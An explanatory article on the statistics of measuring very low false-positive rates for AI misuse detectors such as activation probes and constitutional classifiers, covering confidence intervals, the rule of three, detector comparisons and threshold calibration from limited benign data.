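# Measuring very low false-positive rates of AI misuse detectors from limited benign data

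## What does a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand mean, and why is it wanted?

A misuse detector is a classifier that scores requests to an AI model, or whole conversations with it, for signs of harmful use, such as seeking help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these detectors alongside their large language models because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it answers anyway. The detector has to run on everything people send, and nearly all of that is harmless, so developers want it to flag at most about one in ten thousand harmless requests. A test set of a few thousand requests is too small to show whether a detector meets that target.

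### Scores, thresholds and two rates that look alike

The detector gives each request a score, which is higher the more the request resembles misuse. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system flags any request that scores above it. Depending on its design, the system may then refuse the request, send it to a less capable model, or send it to a person for review. The detector's operating point is the threshold in use, together with the false-positive and detection rates it gives. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests.

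Many recent detectors are activation probes. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind, as defined in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token and averages the sums over the prompt. This takes little extra computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion. A developer can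 therefore run a probe on all traffic.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests that the detector flags. The flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags, benign or not. If π is the share of requests that are misuse and D is the share of misuse that the detector catches, then

flag rate = π × D + (1 − π) × FPR.

When misuse is extremely rare, the first term is close to zero and the flag rate nearly equals the FPR. Otherwise the two can differ a good deal. For example, if 3 in 10,000 requests are misuse and the detector catches 90% of them, a flag rate of 5 in 10,000 corresponds to an FPR of only about 2.3 in 10,000. The flag rate is an upper limit on the FPR for any detector that flags misuse at a higher rate than benign requests.

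Flag rates and FPRs are easy to confuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define their headline figure of 0.05% as the proportion of production queries refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's post about the same system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on "harmless queries", which would be an FPR. The paper's wording takes precedence. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic, which is reasonable for estimating computing costs. But a misuse share of 0.02%, though negligible for that purpose, would still be quite large relative to a flag rate of 0.05%.

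The FPR also depends on what the developer means to block. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited use to benign use. The second class includes penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers block penetration testing on purpose, so a block on an honest tester is not a false positive under the policy. Blocks on debugging or secure coding do count as false positives, and Anthropic accepts some of them in order to miss fewer harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a "safety margin", a threshold set so that the classifiers also block requests the company knows are likely benign.

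Measures that average over all thresholds are a poor substitute for the false-positive rate (FPR) at the threshold in use. The most common is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It depends mostly on thresholds that no developer would deploy. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a version with a logarithmic scale, covering FPRs from 10% down to 0.1%, because they found the detection rate at any single FPR too noisy. The lowest FPR in that range is still ten times higher than one in ten thousand. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when developers updated the model under a probe and left the threshold alone, the FPR at that threshold moved while AUROC changed little, and a check based on AUROC missed most of the failures.

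### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Take a hypothetical service that receives 100 million requests a day, of which one in a million is misuse. That makes 100 harmful requests. A detector that catches 90% of them produces 90 correct flags a day. The number of false flags depends almost entirely on the FPR:

| FPR | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
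| 1% | about 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

So at a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, fewer than 1% of flags are correct. Catching every harmful request would add only ten correct flags a day, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would remove about 9,000 false ones. The share of correct flags also depends on how common misuse is. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same detector would catch 9,000 harmful requests a day, and nearly half its flags would be correct.

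How much a false flag matters depends on how the service responds to it. If people review the flags and each reviewer checks 200 a day, the service needs about 50 reviewers at an FPR of one in ten thousand and about 5,000 at 1%. If a flag only causes a refusal, 10,000 needless refusals among 100 million requests may be acceptable. If a single flag closed the user's account, about 99 in every 100 closures would be wrong. One in ten thousand is therefore a plausible target for refusing requests but far too high for punishing people automatically.

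Experience with deployed systems also suggests that false-positive rates need to be low, at least for refusals. The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic. On the hypothetical service, that would be 380,000 requests a day. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that this rate, along with a 23% increase in computation, limited how far Anthropic could deploy the system. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary, non-cyber requests.

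Developers sometimes accept much higher rates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release. A rate of one in ten thousand is a compromise between annoying users and risking misuse, and a developer who thinks the risk has grown will accept a higher rate.

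### Per request, per user, per session

A false-positive rate of one in ten thousand per request can still affect many users. Someone who sends 1,000 requests, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false flag, has a 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%, chance of getting at least one. After 10,000 requests the chance is 63%, and software that sends requests on a user's behalf can reach 10,000 requests quickly. Independence is doubtful, though, since a toxicologist's requests, for example, resemble each other. In practice, false flags probably fall repeatedly on a smaller number of people.

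The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare rates per session with rates per request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If every session held 100 independent requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.05% of requests. That would equal a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries, although 5% looks a hundred times worse. With 20 requests a session, it would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how long sessions are and how flags cluster within them.

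Some detectors use a smaller unit, recomputing the score as the model writes its answer and blocking the rest once the score crosses the threshold. Whether an answer is flagged then depends on its highest score, so a long answer has more chances to cause a false flag than a short one. This is one reason Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average their probe's output over neighbouring tokens, to make it less likely that a single odd token stops an answer.

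### Systems with two stages

A developer can keep the final false-positive rate low without requiring every component to have a low rate. In a two-stage system, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends the requests it flags to a classifier that uses more. A first-stage flag causes the user at most a slight delay, so the first stage can flag far more than one request in ten thousand. It should do so because a harmful request that scores below the first threshold never reaches the second stage.

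In the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, the first stage is an activation probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system computed a weighted sum of the raw scores from the probe (weight 0.55) and a larger classifier (weight 0.45), and refused if the sum was too high. It refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a cyber safeguard with the same structure. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds on the probe. They let exchanges with low scores pass, flag those with high scores, and consult a language model only for those in between. OpenAI's first stage, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, is a topic filter that checks whether the content concerns biology.

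The FPR of a system that flags only escalated requests is the share of benign requests that the first stage escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage then flags. The second share has to be measured on escalated requests, because multiplying the two detectors' separate FPRs can give the wrong answer if their errors are correlated. Suppose the first stage escalates 5.5% of benign requests and the second stage, run alone, would flag 0.1% of them. The combined FPR would be 0.0055% if their errors were independent, but 0.1%, about eighteen times as high, if the first stage also escalated every benign request that the second would flag. Real systems fall somewhere between. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe and their external classifier agreed less closely than two external classifiers did, which is encouraging, but they measured this on jailbreak attempts,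 not benign traffic.

### What rates have developers reached?

The most useful published figures come from the same paper, which compares four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first row below shows the 2025 system for comparison.

| System | How it works | Production traffic refused | Per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.38% | 38 |
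| Last generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 7.3 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the answer together with the prompt | 0.038% | 3.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier escalates to a larger one | 0.036% | 3.6 |
| Production grade | A probe escalates to a probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 5.0 |

All of these are refusal rates on live traffic, the last from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. They include any harmful requests that the systems correctly refused, so the FPRs are lower by some unknown amount. Four of the five rates are already within a factor of eight of one in ten thousand. Anthropic preferred the production-grade version even though it refused slightly more than the cascade did. It used about an eighth of the computing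 power, and attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query.

The narrow subject probably helps, since few people ask about anything close to nerve agents. Each added subject brings its own false positives, so five detectors, each with an FPR of one in ten thousand, could together flag up to five benign requests in ten thousand. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. That breadth and the wide safety margin partly explain the figure of up to 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure also includes correct blocks, so it is an upper bound on the disruption and not a measurement of the FPR. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that a further safeguard, against using the model to develop other frontier language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the estimate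 was for a first version, which the company then changed. Later announcements gave relative improvements. In August 2026 Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model in its testing, and in September it said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand on data chosen for being benign. Its guardrail scores both queries and answers. On answers, the average rate over five public datasets was 0.01% with one guarded model, Ling-3.0-flash, and 0.04% with another, Ling-3.0-tiny. The datasets consist largely of mathematics problems, programming exercises, science questions and general instructions, all of which are far from misuse. Kramár and colleagues stress that the difficult benign requests in cybersecurity are the defensive ones, because they look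 so much like attacks. The 0.01% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the guardrail would wrongly flag defensive requests.

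## How many benign requests does it take to measure so small a rate?

Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is one in ten thousand and a developer runs it on 10,000 benign requests. The developer has a 37% chance of seeing no flags, a 37% chance of seeing one, an 18% chance of seeing two and an 8% chance of seeing more, so the measured rate could be 0%, 0.01%, 0.02% or higher. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand takes at least about 30,000 benign requests, and measuring it to within 10% takes nearly four million.

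### The exact interval

These calculations assume that the developer fixed the threshold beforehand, using other data, and that the test requests are independent draws from the benign traffic the detector will meet. Each request then has the same chance p of a flag, where p is the true FPR. The number of flags X among n requests follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

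The observed rate, k/n, is the natural estimate of the true rate, p. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the data. The "95%" describes the method rather than any single interval. If many developers each drew a test set and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The most widely used exact interval comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, who also drew charts for planning sample sizes. The method turns a statistical test inside out. For each candidate value of p, the developer works out how surprising the observed count k would be if that were the true rate. If the candidate is too high, so few flags would be improbable, and if it is too low, so many would be. The 95% interval keeps every candidate for which both probabilities are at least 2.5%. Its two ends solve

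P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper end, and P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower end,

except that the lower end is 0 when there are no flags. Take ten flags in 100,000 requests. The upper end is 1.84 in 10,000, because a detector with that rate would produce 18.4 flags on average and ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is 0.48 in 10,000, where the average would be 4.8 flags and the chance of ten or more is again 2.5%. Software finds the ends from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1: they are the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

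MIT's course handout *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) proves that this interval contains the true rate p at least 95% of the time. Both ends of the interval rise with the number of flags, so it lies entirely below p only when the count is unusually low and entirely above p only when the count is unusually high. Each of these happens less than 2.5% of the time. No ordinary interval can reach exactly 95% for every p. The count is a whole number, so there are only n + 1 possible intervals, and the coverage (the chance that the interval contains p) jumps whenever p crosses the end of one of them.

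### Why the textbook interval fails, and what Wilson changed

Introductory courses teach a simpler formula, which treats the count as if it followed a normal distribution:

k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n].

With no flags, the part under the root is zero and the interval shrinks to 0, as if the developer had proved that the detector never flags a benign request. With one flag in 10,000 requests, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 in 10,000, even though a rate can't be negative. The formula estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so a count that is low by chance makes the estimate too low and the interval too narrow.

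The standard comparison of intervals is *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), which computes how often each kind contains the true value. At a true rate of 0.5%, the textbook 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops suddenly because the interval from a sample with exactly one event has an upper limit of about 2.96 events. At 592 observations the expected number of events reaches 2.96, so the interval from every such sample now misses the true rate. At a true rate of one in ten thousand, the same drop, from about 94% to 79%, happens at 29,600 requests. Many textbooks allow this interval when the expected number of events is at least five. The developer cannot check this condition without knowing the true rate, and Brown and colleagues show that coverage can fall to 87.5% even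 when it holds.

Kramár and colleagues use the normal approximation to compute error bars for one of their classifiers, a prompted language model, and cut off any part below zero. Those bars don't shrink to zero width because they describe a weighted average over nine datasets, and the classifier made errors on all nine. But the formula would assign no uncertainty to a dataset without errors.

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, kept the normal approximation but computed the uncertainty from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The ends of the interval are the two values of p that solve

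(k/n − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n,

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The solutions are

[k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(1 − k/n) + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

With no flags, this interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/n, so it does not collapse.

The three methods compare as follows when the observed rate is exactly one in ten thousand. All intervals are two-sided 95% intervals, in flags per 10,000 requests.

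| Flags | Requests | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Textbook normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.18 to 5.66 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.48 to 1.84 | 0.54 to 1.84 | 0.38 to 1.62 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

Statisticians disagree about which interval to prefer. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval for small samples and a simplified version of it for samples above 40. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence requires. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, in a comment published with the article, reply that exceeding the stated confidence is better than falling short of it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports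 that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason.

Corcoran and Mehta have the better argument when a developer is promising a maximum FPR for a detector. The table shows that the exact interval is only slightly wider, with almost the same upper end. Wilson's method also becomes too optimistic if the developer wants only an upper limit. The one-sided 95% version uses z = 1.645, which gives about 2.71/n when there are no flags. A detector with that true rate would produce no flags 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% the developer meant to allow.

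### The rule of three

When there are no flags, the exact upper limit has a simple form. The chance that n benign requests produce no flags is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to Hanley and urges surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation has had no complications.

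To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below one in ten thousand, the developer needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 = 29,956 benign requests with no flags. For 99% confidence, the number is 46,050. If the developer tests only 3,000 requests and none are flagged, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

The rule of three is one-sided, since it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% there, which gives an upper limit of about 3.69/n and requires 36,887 requests. A developer who only wants to show that the rate is low can reasonably use a one-sided bound, but should choose it before seeing the data. The MIT handout gives an example with 20 trials in which someone plans a two-sided 99% interval and switches to the one-sided limit after seeing no events. For some true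 rates, coverage then falls to 98.7%.

A test that allows no flags is also hard to pass. If the true rate is half the target, at one in 20,000, the chance of no flags in 29,956 requests is only 22%. Allowing a few flags and testing more requests makes it more likely that a good detector passes, while a detector at exactly one in ten thousand still passes only 5% of the time:

| Flags allowed | Requests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
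|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | about 194,400 | 82% | over 99.9% |

So 30,000 requests are enough only if the detector's false-positive rate is far below the target. A developer who expects a rate of half the target should plan for nearly 200,000.

The developer also has to choose a row in advance. Suppose a detector fails the first test, and the developer then adds requests to reach 47,400 and allows one flag in total. A detector with a false-positive rate of exactly one in ten thousand now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

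### Precision depends on the number of flags

Showing that a rate is below a limit is easier than measuring it. When flags are rare, the standard deviation of their number is about the square root of the number expected. The relative margin of error of a 95% interval is therefore about 1.96/√k, where k is the number of flags. To get a relative margin r, the developer needs

k = (1.96/r)² flags, or n = (1.96/r)²/p requests.

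Measuring the FPR to within ±50% takes about 15 flags, ±20% takes 96, and ±10% takes 384. At a rate of one in ten thousand, collecting that many flags takes about 154,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million requests, respectively. At an FPR of 1%, a margin of ±10% takes only about 38,000 requests. For the same relative precision, a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many requests.

High precision is often unnecessary. A developer deciding whether to deploy a detector may only need to know whether it flags one benign request in ten thousand or five, and 100,000 benign requests are enough to tell these rates apart. But ten flags in 100,000 requests would not show that the rate is below one in ten thousand, since the confidence interval extends to 1.84 in ten thousand.

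### How to read a reported zero

*The First Positive* (2000) shows how much the meaning of a positive result can depend on whether the false-positive rate is zero or just very low. Its example is a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 people, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition, but if the rate is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of them do. The data are consistent with both rates. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3 in 10,000, at which only 1.7% of positive results would be correct. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that clinical studies with no adverse events commonly leave out the confidence interval, because the usual approximate formulas do not work.

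A false-positive rate of zero reported for an AI safeguard also needs an upper bound. Kramár and colleagues report an FPR of 0.0% on 812 long benign prompts for one of their probes, which uses an attention mechanism to weight the tokens. A single flag would have given 0.12%, so the probe flagged none of them. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.37%, which is 37 times one in ten thousand. The same probe missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, so it may have had no false positives because it rarely flags long prompts of any kind. In a second set of results, with thresholds that put more weight on avoiding false positives, a simple linear probe also had no false positives on long prompts, but it missed every long attack.

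The bound of 0.37% also assumes that nobody singled out the probe because it flagged no benign requests. The main results cover 16 classifiers. If each had a true false-positive rate of 0.37% and their errors were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them flagged none.

Three of the probes in the second set of results had no false positives on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Every published rate on that dataset is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that it contains 61 conversations. If so, the upper bound on each probe's false-positive rate is 4.8%, and the true rates could be hundreds of times higher than one in ten thousand.

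For probes, the paper's error bars show how much the combined error would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions of a probe from different random starting points and picked the best one. This helps in comparing probe designs, but it doesn't account for the chance that another 812 prompts would have produced a few flags.

Their set of short benign prompts is much larger, with 33,132 in the test set. If the probe had flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would have been 0.9 in 10,000, just low enough to meet the target. The lowest rate they report is 0.04%, or about 13 flags, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 6.7 in 10,000. The set was therefore large enough to show that the probe's false-positive rate at that threshold was above 1 in 10,000.

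Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes SkillFortify, a scanner for skills, the add-ons that people install in AI agents. SkillFortify examines software rather than requests, but the same statistics apply. It flagged none of 270 benign skills, and Bhardwaj gives a Wilson interval from 0% to 1.40%. The exact upper limit is 1.36% if two-sided and 1.10% if one-sided. The stated goal was a rate below 5%, and 59 benign skills with no flags would have been enough to show that. The 270 skills are split evenly among three formats, so the one-sided upper limit for any one format is 3.3%.

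Bhardwaj points out that a program generated the benign skills so that they contained nothing malicious, and that real skills, which often run other programs and connect to the internet, would be a harder test. Generating 30,000 more would bring the upper bound below one in ten thousand, but only for generated skills. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling from a given source, so it cannot correct for a source that differs from real traffic.

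### Telling two detectors apart

Comparing two detectors takes more data than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose their true FPRs are p₁ and p₂, and the developer runs each on a separate set of benign requests. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, each detector needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² requests,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the normal value that corresponds to an 80% chance. Distinguishing one in ten thousand from two in ten thousand takes about 235,000 requests for each detector. Small improvements are far harder to detect. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared refused 3.8 and 3.6 in 10,000 production requests. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 14.5 million requests for each system.

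Running both detectors on the same requests is more efficient. A request that both detectors flag, or that neither flags, has no bearing on which one has the higher rate. Only the disagreements matter. If the two detectors have the same FPR, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the developer can check whether the split is too uneven to be chance. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. If b is the share of requests that only the first detector flags and c is the share that only the second flags, the number of requests needed is about

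n = 7.85 × (b + c)/(b − c)².

The gain depends on how many flags the detectors share. If they share none, then b + c equals p₁ + p₂ and the formula gives the same n as before, although one set of requests now serves both detectors. The gain is largest when the detector with the higher rate flags everything that the other one flags:

| True rates per 10,000 | Separate sets: requests for each detector | One set, no flags in common | One set, all of the better detector's flags in common |
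|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 235,000 | 235,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 785,000 | 785,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 and 1.1 | 16.5 million | 16.5 million | 785,000 |

Two versions of one detector probably flag many of the same requests, so a developer checking an update should run both on the same set. A probe and a separate language-model classifier may flag fewer requests in common, so using the same set for both would save fewer requests.

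In the main results of Kramár and colleagues, for example, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long prompts, and the probe they selected for further experiments flagged ten (1.23%). The probes therefore disagreed on ten prompts, all in the same direction. If their FPRs were equal, a split that uneven would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)^10, or 0.2%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. With the thresholds from the second set of results, the probes flagged zero and three prompts. If the rates were equal, a three-to-zero split would occur 25% of the time, so those results do not show which probe has the lower FPR. With fewer than six disagreements, even a completely one-sided split is not significant at the 5% level.

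### What a Bayesian interval adds

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the FPR is below one in ten thousand, which a 95% confidence interval does not. It needs a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the test. Using a beta distribution as the prior makes the calculation easy. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the detector flags k of n requests, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior acts roughly like an earlier test of a + b requests, of which the detector flagged a.

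Analysts commonly use one of two priors when they want to assume as little as possible. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The two lead to nearly the same answer when there are plenty of flags, but the choice matters when there are none. The table gives 95% upper bounds per 10,000 requests, meaning the true FPR has a 95% probability of being below the rate shown.

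| Prior | No flags in 30,000 | Ten flags in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.64 | 1.63 |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 10,000) | 0.75 | 1.54 |
| Based on an earlier version, Beta(5, 20,000) | 1.83 | 1.82 |

The uniform prior gives almost exactly the same bound as the rule of three. The Jeffreys bound is 36% lower than the exact bound when there are no flags, but only 4% lower when there are ten. Under the Jeffreys prior, about 19,200 requests without a flag are enough to claim a rate below one in ten thousand, compared with 29,956 for the exact method. This difference comes entirely from the prior. If the true rate were just above the Jeffreys bound, the detector would still produce no flags in about 15% of samples that size. Brown and colleagues generally favour the Jeffreys interval, but because of this weakness they propose a modified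 version that uses the Clopper-Pearson upper limit when there are no events.

The optimistic prior in the table has the same form as one Jovanovic and Levy used in 1997. With Beta(1, b), the rule of three becomes 3/(n + b), as Richard Browne mentions in a letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. Setting b to 10,000 gives the developer credit for 10,000 requests that nobody tested. Priors can also bring in real information. The last row assumes that an earlier version of the detector flagged 5 of 20,000 benign requests and that the new version has the same false-positive rate. Even after 30,000 requests without a flag, the bound stays well above the target. If the developer has good reason to think the new version is better, that prior is too pessimistic.

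Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using such information openly. They warn that supposedly neutral priors can conflict, and that a cautious upper bound can mislead when someone later uses it as an estimate. The hypothetical service receives 100 million requests a day, and its detector flagged none of 30,000 benign test requests. Planning for the upper bound of one in ten thousand means preparing for 10,000 false flags a day. The posterior mean is about 3,300 a day under the uniform prior and 1,700 under the Jeffreys prior. A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire would do better to consider the whole range than only the upper bound. For a public claim that the rate is below one in ten thousand, the exact bound is safer because it does not depend on the developer's beliefs about the detector.

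## How should a threshold be set from a finite benign set?

The confidence intervals above apply to a threshold that the developer has already fixed. Developers usually choose the threshold by running the detector on a calibration set of benign requests, sorting the scores and picking a value that very few of them exceed. A different calibration set would have given a different threshold, so the rate on new benign requests (the realised FPR) can differ a good deal from the rate the developer was aiming for (the target FPR). With 10,000 calibration requests, a threshold at the highest score gives a realised FPR of one in ten thousand on average, but there is a 13.5% chance that the realised FPR is more than twice that. To be 95% sure of meeting a target of one in ten thousand with this method, the developer needs at least 29,956 calibration requests.

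### How the realised rate varies

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the k-th largest of n benign scores (an order statistic) and flags any request that scores strictly above it. A new benign request from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it if it takes one of the top k. The chance of a false flag is therefore k/(n + 1).

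That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. To see how much the rate varies from one set to another, replace each calibration score with the share of benign traffic that scores higher. For a randomly chosen benign request, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since 5% of requests are in the top 5%, 10% are in the top 10%, and so on. The n scores become n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the realised FPR is the k-th smallest of them. This has a known distribution:

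realised FPR ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1), with mean k/(n + 1).

The result does not depend on the distribution of the scores, so it holds for both a probe and a large language-model classifier. It requires that the calibration requests are independent, that no scores are tied, and that new requests come from the same source. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this old idea to the tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks.

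For n = 10,000 and k = 1, the chance that the realised FPR exceeds x is (1 − x)^10,000. This chance is 37% for an FPR of one in ten thousand, 13.5% for two in ten thousand, and 5% for three in ten thousand. The median FPR is 0.69 in ten thousand, so most developers who use this rule do better than the target, but a minority do much worse.

An easy off-by-one error is to choose the threshold so that the detector flags exactly one of the 10,000 calibration requests, which seems to match the target. If the threshold is at the second-largest score, then k = 2, the average realised FPR is two in ten thousand, and the chance of exceeding the target is 74%.

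More data narrows the spread. The standard deviation of the realised FPR is roughly its mean divided by √k, so the spread again depends on the number of benign requests in the extreme tail. In the table, the developer chooses k so that the average realised FPR equals the target of one in ten thousand.

| Calibration requests | k | Middle 95% of realised FPRs, per 10,000 | Chance of exceeding the target | Chance of exceeding twice the target |
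|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 3.69 | 37% | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.48 to 1.71 | 46% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 49% | under 0.001% |

With a large calibration set, the realised rate stays close to the target but still exceeds it about half the time. The usual guarantee in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the scores of past examples to set error rates for new ones, has the same limitation. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) note that the guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution, whereas someone deploying a system gets a single draw from it. In their example, with 30 calibration scores and a target error rate of 10%, the realised rate exceeds 15% about 15% of the time. They also show that dependence among the calibration scores affects the distribution differently from a change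 in new traffic.

### A threshold that meets the target with high confidence

A developer who wants more than an even chance of meeting the target has to set the threshold higher. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a rule for how much higher. Neyman-Pearson classification means catching as many positives as possible while keeping the FPR below a fixed limit. The paper first simulates the obvious method, which takes the lowest threshold whose FPR on the data is at most 5%. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of the classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, as the Beta distribution predicts. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

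Their rule follows from a short argument. Let α be the target FPR, and let s be the score that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. The developer's threshold is too low if it falls below s. This happens when fewer than k of the calibration scores are above s. Each calibration score has a chance α of being above s, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution, and

P(realised FPR > α) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1).

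The developer picks an acceptable risk δ of missing the target, then uses the largest k for which the probability of missing it is at most δ. With 100,000 calibration requests and a target of one in ten thousand, about ten scores should be above s. Setting the threshold at the fifth-largest score misses the target if four or fewer scores are above s, which has a 2.9% chance of happening. With the sixth-largest score, the risk rises to 6.7%, the chance that five or fewer are above s. For δ = 5%, the developer therefore uses k = 5.

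| Calibration requests | k to meet the target on average | k to meet it with 95% confidence | Average realised FPR at 95% confidence, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | none | – |
| 30,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
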